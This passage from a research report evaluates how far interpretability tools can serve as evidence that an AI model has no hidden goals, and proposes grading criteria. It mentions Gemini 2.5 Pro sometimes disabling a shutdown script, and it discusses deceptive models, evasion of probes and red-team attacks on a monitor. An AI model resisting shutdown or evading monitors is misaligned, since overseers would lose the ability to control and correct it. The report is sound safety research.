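Companies may also judge a method ready because they need it. The managers in GAO's studies sometimes accepted immature technologies because their programmes could not proceed without them. An AI company that can no longer rely on written reasoning will have a similar motive to trust its internal monitors. Lindsey calls for improving and evaluating these monitors as well as deploying them, which is the right response if companies evaluate them before a release depends on the result.

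### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported a similar decline, finding the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding concerns how far people can rely on reading a model's reasoning, and it is not evidence that OpenAI has something better to use instead. OpenAI's reported talks with Goodfire suggest that it sees value in interpretability, but commercial interest does not show that any release depended on it.

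Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction a year before Anthropic's. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now chooses practical problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and suit its particular skills, and it measures progress by experiment.

DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests fit this approach, but they are a safeguard against misuse by users. Anthropic used interpretability in its risk reports as evidence about the model's own goals.

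Two leading interpretability teams have thus moved from trying to explain whole models to narrower tasks whose results they can check. This is a sensible way to make the methods useful. It also means a company should not base a release argument on soon having a complete explanation of its model.

### What outside reviewers have checked

Anthropic gave METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, an extended, unredacted version of its first sabotage risk report and let it request information directly from many parts of the company. Bowman says METR disagreed with some details but agreed that Anthropic had shown the risk to be very low. An internal team whose job is to challenge such arguments reached the same conclusion after its own analysis. Both reviews assessed the overall argument, so their agreement does not show that the interpretability evidence within it was reliable.

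A METR staff member also tested one of the safeguards directly, spending three weeks attacking the automated system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models. Anthropic reported in April that the attacks revealed several new weaknesses, none as severe as those it already knew about. Such a test provides much better evidence about a monitor than a review of its description. In an equivalent test of interpretability, outsiders would train models with hidden goals and see how many of those goals the company's researchers could find.

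METR agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the company's reading of the model's words and actions. To test the claim that the model had private doubts, they would also need access to the model to recompute its activations, the interpretability tools, and some cases in which the right answer was already known.

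## Criteria for rating interpretability methods, with a worked rating

Nobody appears to have published a readiness scale for interpretability methods. The closest thing is a web page, *Mechanistic Interpretability Toolchains*, where the technology research firm Envisioning rates tools for reverse-engineering models at level 3 of 9 without giving its criteria. A single level would also hide large differences between methods, because some circuit searches have worked only on toy networks, while attribution graphs have helped Anthropic investigate commercial models.

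Researchers have made several other proposals for judging interpretability evidence, and these contain most of the criteria that a readiness scale would need.

### Five dimensions for judging an explanation

Researchers can use SAE features, circuits or steering vectors to change a model's behaviour, but they usually score each of these differently. They judge an SAE by its reconstruction error, a circuit by how much of the behaviour it reproduces, and a steering vector by how far the behaviour shifts. Barez and colleagues want researchers to evaluate all such methods on the same five dimensions:

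- **Attribution faithfulness:** does the importance that a method assigns to a part of the model match the effect of changing that part?
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for?
- **Stability:** do the findings survive changes that should not matter, such as a new random starting point or a rephrased prompt?
- **Causal validity:** are the parts necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it?
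- **Human interpretability:** does the explanation help people predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors?

They suggest formulas for each dimension. For causal validity, let M be a score for the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − M(parts switched off) / M(normal)

sufficiency = M(everything else switched off) / M(normal)

specificity = effect on this behaviour / total effect on this and other behaviours

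Suppose M measures how strongly the model in the login example tends to leave the flaw out of its review. The score is normally 10. It falls to 3 when researchers switch off a proposed circuit, and to 8 when they switch off everything except the circuit. Necessity is then 0.7 and sufficiency 0.8. If switching off the circuit also changes the scores for two unrelated behaviours by 2 and 1, specificity is 7/(7 + 2 + 1), or 0.7.

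Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report results on all five dimensions, including poor results, and to compare each method with baselines such as random directions and single neurons. They concede that any pass mark may be arbitrary until someone calibrates it, and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

A bigger problem for safety cases is that researchers can calculate these causal scores only for behaviours they already know about, so they cannot calculate M for a hidden goal they have not found. A method could score well on every behaviour its developers studied and still miss the one that matters. The framework is therefore better suited to investigating known behaviours than to finding unknown ones.

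### Hubinger's ladder of transparency tools

*A Transparency and Interpretability Tech Tree* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes "best-case" transparency, which means understanding some part of a model well, from "worst-case" transparency, which means being able to answer questions about the whole model. Working out what one attention head does is a best-case problem, while establishing whether a model has a hidden goal anywhere is a worst-case one.

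Hubinger arranged the problems into eight levels, roughly in order of difficulty:

| What the tools let developers do | For parts of a model | For a whole model that is not deceptive | For a whole model that may be deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the finished model | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Understand how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Train on the tool's results without making the tool unreliable | 3 | 6 | 8 |

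A deceptive model, in Hubinger's sense, behaves well during training because it understands the process and is playing along. The first two rows share level 7 because Hubinger doubted that anyone could understand such a model without watching it develop.

Hubinger's example of a model that cares about gold coins illustrates the last row. A tool reveals this goal, and the developers train the model until the tool no longer finds it. The tool is robust to training only if the model has really stopped caring about gold coins. In 2022, Hubinger thought there had been essentially no progress on this kind of robustness, even for parts of a model.

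A developer may not know whether a level 4 tool is enough, because the tool is reliable only if the model is not deceptive, and the tool cannot establish that. Hubinger suggested getting around this by using level 6 tools to prevent something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. This works only if deception does require it, and Hubinger noted that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

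An assessor could not use the ladder to rate a current method, because its levels are research goals without tests. Hubinger admitted that it was unclear what "really solved" would mean for any level. But the ladder adds two requirements that matter for a safety case: a tool must cover the whole model and be robust to training.

### Judging methods by practical tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team propose a more immediate standard. They recommend choosing a real safety goal, or "North Star", and then a "proxy task", a measurable problem on a current model that should indicate progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task would change the researchers' minds about how close they are to the goal.

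They reached this view partly through their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they tried to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how much error was acceptable or what an SAE with lower error could do. They learned far more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests.

They also advise trying simple methods first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told that it would be shut down partway through, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team found confusion in the model's written reasoning about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so nobody needed to examine its activations. This is a good argument for comparing interpretability with simpler methods, though the comparison will have to be repeated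 as written reasoning becomes less informative.

A proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the task and the goal might diverge. Amer's *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (2026) broadly supports their approach but objects that this advice does not explain how anyone would notice that a task had stopped tracking the goal. In tests for hidden goals, noticing this would require knowing whether planted flaws still resemble natural ones, which researchers cannot check directly.

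In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman criticises the proposal for leaving "concrete task" undefined. If an auditor uses SAE explanations to decide whether a model's training data included toxic comments, Hullman wants researchers to specify the possible facts, how often each is true, the information the auditor sees, the auditor's options, and how the answers will be scored. Without these details, a result can be meaningless. For example, if 5 in 100 models had toxic training data and the score is accuracy, an auditor who always answers "no" scores 95 percent.

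It is also useful, as Hullman recommends, to calculate the best score an ideal auditor could achieve with and without the information. If the two scores are close, the task is a poor test of any method. Hullman also argues that a different explanation method cannot raise the ideal auditor's score, because explanations only rearrange information that is already there. That holds if the auditor could already use everything the explanation is based on. But an auditor who sees only prompts and replies lacks the activations, and two models can give the same reply for different reasons, so an explanation based on the activations could raise the best score that auditor can achieve.

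### A grading scheme for claims about mechanisms

Mechanistic Validity, a website whose main pages name no authors, offers the proposal most like a ladder of evidence. It grades claims about how a model works on a five-level scale from "proposed" to "validated (within scope)", and the weakest kind of evidence for a claim limits its grade. Its *Case Studies* page gives claims based on SAE features and probes the lowest grade, the indirect object circuit the second-lowest, and an algorithm for modular addition in a toy model the top grade.

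The scheme needs clearer rules before other people can apply it. The *Verdicts* page uses a circuit for comparing years as a typical example of the third grade, but *Case Studies* puts the same circuit in the second. The grades also apply to explanations rather than detectors, so a probe that reliably detected harmful requests would still get a low grade if nobody knew whether the model used the direction the probe reads.

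### Where NASA's approach transfers and where it breaks

Several of NASA's rules suit interpretability with little change. An assessor can rate a method for one use at a time, require tests in a relevant environment, and repeat the rating when something important changes. NASA also requires a team to predict its results before a test, and Bugaud proposes a close equivalent in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. Researchers would register a prediction before generating the test data, then check it blind on models they have not used before. Next they would change the relevant part of the model by varying amounts, and finally they would test whether the claim holds for new kinds of data.

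Other parts of NASA's approach rely on trusted instruments. Engineers testing a radiator can check its temperature with a thermometer, but interpretability researchers have no trusted instrument for measuring a model's goals. Testing methods on models with planted flaws partly solves this problem, but it measures performance only on the flaws that someone thought to plant.

Spacecraft engineers also have more time. Terrain relative navigation took 32 years to get from first ideas to a landing on Mars, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. A company cannot repeat years of tests for each model, but it can keep a standard procedure for building and testing a tool and rerun that procedure on every new model. A good record on earlier models would make another pass more likely, but the company would still need to run the test.

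The most fundamental difference from NASA's setting is that a model can change in response to the tool. A model trained against a probe may learn to evade it, which is why Grosse proposed keeping monitored features out of training. NASA's scale has no level for this because physical conditions such as vacuum, heat and vibration do not adapt to the technology being tested.

### Nine criteria

The criteria below combine these proposals with NASA's and GAO's practice.

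| Criterion | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|
| Stated claim and use | A written claim that names the property, the model, the setting and the decision that depends on the result |
| Detection and false alarm rates | Results on both flawed and sound models, from testers who do not know which are which |
| Gain over a baseline | Better results than the best simpler method, given the same time, data and access |
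| Coverage | A record of which inputs, layers and parts of the computation the search included and which it left out |
| Stability | The same conclusion after retraining the tool and changing its settings within reason |
| Causal tests | A change to what the tool found alters the behaviour as predicted, and a random change of the same size does not |
| Transfer to new models | Similar error rates on models that played no part in the tool's development |
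| Reliability under training pressure | Similar detection rates on flawed models that developers have trained to evade the tool |
| Independent assessment | Outsiders rerun the tests and supply some of the test models themselves |

A method can be rated only against a stated claim. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, also judges evidence claim by claim. To support a feature's label, for example, researchers need to test it on new examples and show that it does not fit neighbouring features equally well. To support a claim about a mechanism, they need evidence about the computation in the unmodified model.

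A narrower claim is usually easier to support. Vasquez and colleagues describe work for the European Commission that charts readiness against generality, in which only narrow AI applications reach the highest readiness levels. The claim "this probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks" can therefore deserve a much better rating than "this probe detects bad intentions", even if the probe is the same.

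Stability deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports 7,561 defensible versions of one circuit analysis, all on the same model and task. The most common conclusion, reached in 41 percent of the versions, was that the behaviour depended on widely distributed parts in early layers. The next most common, reached in 28 percent, was that it depended on a few parts in late layers. Two versions picked at random reached different conclusions 73 percent of the time, above the 20 percent limit set in advance. Some of these disagreements were only about how many parts were involved, but two versions still disagreed about whether the parts were in early, middle or late layers about 57 percent of the time.

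A company that reported only one of these analyses could honestly give either answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that separate training runs should reliably produce equivalent features, partly because researchers otherwise have to relabel them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) partly addresses instability in circuits with a procedure that reruns the circuit search on random subsets of the data and provides guarantees about the stability of the result.

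A good score on a causal test is not enough without a statement of the assumptions behind it. In a position paper on causal claims in interpretability, Lin and Liu (2026) complain that researchers often report a measure such as faithfulness as if it established a cause. They want researchers to list the assumptions their causal claim depends on, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Causal tests matter less when the claim is only about the input, as with a filter for harmful requests.

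A failed causal test also does not rule out a causal role. Suppose researchers steer against a "hide the flaw" direction and the review stays the same. The model might still use the information at another layer or respond only to a stronger change. Under the rule in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), the researchers should therefore conclude only that they have not established a causal role for that direction.

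To test reliability under training pressure, developers could train copies of their planted test models to lower the tool's score while keeping the flaw. They would then measure how often the tool still detected the flaw. Using copies means that the model they plan to release isn't trained on the monitored features. For a filter against misuse, the equivalent pressure comes from users who adapt their prompts to evade it.

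An independent assessor has to do more than read the developer's account. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes a checklist that a language model can use to audit a written explanation of a circuit. The checklist counts missing or unclear evidence as a failure. A toy account of the indirect object circuit met most of the requirements but failed because it did not include tests with several random starting points or alternative ways of removing parts. Such an audit can quickly find gaps in a report, but it cannot show whether the reported experiments were sound.

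### Four grades and a cap

Each criterion other than the stated claim gets one of four grades:

- **None:** there is no relevant evidence, or the evidence suggests that the method fails.
- **Early:** the method has worked in tests that its developers designed, or only in some realistic conditions.
- **Tested:** it has worked on realistic cases that differ from those used to build it, and more than one team has measured the results.
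- **Dependable:** outsiders have confirmed the results under the conditions of use, including on cases designed to defeat the method.

Missing evidence counts as "none". The lowest relevant grade caps the overall rating, as under NASA's weakest-link rule. The rating lapses when the company changes the model.

All the criteria apply when a method is used to rule out a problem, but fewer apply when it is used to find one, because investigators can check each lead separately. If the tool is unstable, covers only part of the model or can be evaded, they lose leads but are not falsely reassured. The cap for finding a problem therefore depends on four criteria: blind tests, gain over a baseline, transfer and independent assessment. The blind tests need to show that enough leads are right to justify the work of checking them.

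### What a clean audit is worth

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 5 percent of models of some kind have a hidden goal, and that an audit detects 75 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound models. Out of 2,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal and 1,900 do not:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with a hidden goal | 75 | 25 |
| 1,900 sound models | 190 | 1,710 |

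Of the 1,735 models that pass, 25 have a hidden goal, so passing the audit lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 5 percent to about 1.4 percent. A flag raises it to about 28 percent. Most flagged models are therefore sound, but a company would have a strong reason to investigate them.

The same calculation is shorter in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. With a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, a pass changes the odds as follows:

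new odds = old odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Here the multiplier is 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28. It reduces the old odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, to about 0.015. An assessor can report the multiplier without knowing how common hidden goals are, and readers can apply it to their own estimates. An initial estimate of 20 percent falls to about 6.5 percent, and one of 1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If the tests used unusually obvious flaws and the method detects 30 percent of natural ones, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw only from 5 percent to 3.9 percent. The company would still have reported almost the same work and the same clean result.

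### How many test models are enough

A company can never measure a detection rate exactly, but it can calculate how many tests would support a claim about it. If the true rate is d and the results are independent, the chance of catching all of n flawed models is dⁿ. To claim a rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, the company needs enough tests that a method with a lower rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

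0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The company needs at least 29 tests without a miss to support the claim. If the method misses one model, the company needs 46 tests in all. To support a rate of at least 99 percent, it needs 299 tests without a miss.

Results from small tests look much weaker by this standard. In the exercise Anthropic described with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an investigator caught all three sabotaging models and cleared both sound ones. At 95 percent confidence, three catches out of three show only that the detection rate is at least about 37 percent, and two correct passes out of two show only that the false alarm rate is at most about 78 percent. The true rates could easily be much better, but the test was too small to show it.

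The figure of 29 is also valid only if the test models are representative and independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, each in four versions. A tool that cannot recognise secret loyalty to a country may miss all four models with that behaviour, so 29 variations on a few flaws provide less evidence than 29 different flaws. Choosing a representative set is harder, because nobody has a list of the hidden goals that could arise naturally. The statistics can account for chance in which models were selected, but not for kinds of flaw that nobody included.

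The false alarm rate of a continuous monitor can be hard to verify. Grosse's monitor would be allowed only about one false alarm per 73 million sessions. To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit, a company would need about 219 million sound sessions without an alarm. At a million sessions a day, that takes about seven months, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. It could run the monitor on recorded conversations instead, but it would have to generate the new model's own activations for all of them.

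### A worked rating for text readouts

Rating a text readout, such as a natural language autoencoder (NLA), shows how the grades combine. In this example, the claim that an NLA would reveal a hidden goal in a new language model is used to decide whether to release the model.

The best evidence on detection comes from Anthropic's test with one planted motive, which did not establish a false alarm rate for hidden goals. Detection is therefore "early" for finding a problem and "none" for ruling one out. The gain over a baseline is "early", because the NLA helped only when the auditing agent could not search the relevant training data.

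Coverage is "none" for ruling out a goal, because it is impractical to describe every token of a long transcript, let alone a representative set of transcripts. Stability is also "none", since the motive did not appear in the output of NLAs trained on a later layer. Causal tests are "early": steering changed the NLA's measure of evaluation awareness in the expected direction, but evaluation awareness is a different property from a hidden goal.

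Transfer is rated "early" because several groups have built NLAs for different models but have not shown that the detection rate stays the same across models. Reliability under training pressure is rated "none" because none of the studies described earlier trained a model to evade an NLA. Independent assessment is rated "early" because outside researchers have tested NLAs for open models but not Anthropic's NLAs on Claude.

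"Early" is the lowest of the four grades for finding a problem, and "none" is the lowest grade overall. To improve the rating for ruling out a hidden goal, researchers would have to measure false alarms, cover more of the model's activity, compare separately trained NLAs and try to defeat them, and more examples of successful leads would not raise it.

### Ratings for five methods

The ratings in this table are this report's own, based on the same procedure and the evidence available in early December 2026. Each entry gives the main reason for the grade. Probes appear twice because the evidence differs greatly between their two uses.

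| Method | What the user is looking for | Finding it | Ruling it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | An image classifier's reliance on an irrelevant part of the image | **Early:** no clear benefit to clinicians beyond the prediction itself | **None:** a highlighted lung does not exclude reliance on something else |
| SAEs | A hidden goal | **Early:** searching the training data can work as well | **None:** weak signals can disappear, and features change between training runs |
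| Circuits | A hidden goal | **Early:** researchers already knew about the goal they traced | **None:** each attribution graph explains one token |
| Probes | A hidden goal | **Early:** deception probes also react to acting and sarcasm | **None:** there are no known natural examples to test them on |
| Probes | A user's harmful request | **Tested:** two companies have measured results on realistic prompts or live traffic | **Early:** a good probe still missed 42 percent of attacks hidden in stories |
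| Text readouts | A hidden goal | **Early:** the main test used one planted motive | **None:** there is no false alarm rate, and many details are false |

A clean result from a method rated "none" for ruling something out may still have value, but nobody has enough evidence to say how much, so a safety case should not depend on it. The table omits the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they measured something else, whether recognising a test had improved the model's behaviour.

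Some of these grades are close calls. SAEs arguably deserve "tested" for finding hidden goals, because teams that did not know the answer used them successfully in Anthropic's auditing exercise. Their grade is lower because semantic search, the baseline, also worked well there. The grade might be higher for an outside auditor without access to the training data.

"Early" seems a fair grade for probes that look for hidden goals, although the case for a lower grade is strongest for them. The probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried did not consistently detect evaluation awareness, but evaluation awareness is not a hidden goal, and probes have detected deceptive behaviour in other researchers' tests.

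### False precision

A grade can look more exact than the judgement behind it. Vasquez and colleagues review an experiment in which a language model rated the readiness of eight real prototypes. Its ratings matched those of experts on four and were within one level on another three. If one level of disagreement is common even for ordinary prototypes, assessors could not repeat the distinctions in a nine-level scale for interpretability.

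That is a reason to name the four grades instead of numbering them, since people would be tempted to average numbers. Grading still requires judgement. The line between "early" and "tested" depends on what counts as a realistic case, and 90 percent detection at 95 percent confidence is a convention, which a company might want to make stricter for a more dangerous model. A sensible check would be to have two teams rate the same methods separately and publish their grades before discussing them. If they often disagreed by more than one grade, the definitions would need more work.

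The reason for a grade is also more useful than the grade, so a company that published only grades would leave out information its researchers need. SAEs and circuits both get "none" for ruling out a hidden goal, but an SAE team needs to deal with lost signals and unstable features, while a circuit team needs a way to cover far more than one token at a time.

### Grade inflation

The people who rate a method may need it to pass, as the defence programmes showed. Several of the rules above make a generous rating harder to defend. Missing evidence counts against the method, strong results on one criterion cannot make up for weak results on another, and outsiders must supply some of the test models. A company should also set its pass marks before it sees the results, as *Explanation Multiplicity* did.

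Developers could still learn to pass the tests without improving the method. If they reuse the same models with planted flaws, they will gradually adjust their tools to those models' quirks, even without meaning to. Assessors can keep some models secret and replace them regularly, but this adds to the cost and works only if the new models contain new kinds of flaw.

A rating can also be inflated more subtly after it is assigned. A company could earn "tested" for a probe that detects harmful requests, then cite that rating in an argument that its model has no hidden goals. Each statement would be accurate, but the rating would not support the argument. To prevent this, a reviewer would have to compare the rated claim with the safety case's sub-claim word for word, and reject the evidence if they differ in the property, the model or the setting.

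Strict ratings create the opposite risk, that companies will stop funding methods that rarely get above "none". Keeping separate grades for finding problems and ruling them out reduces that risk, because a method can be worth funding for the leads it provides long before anyone can rely on it to rule problems out. Separate grades also give companies a reason to run the missing tests.
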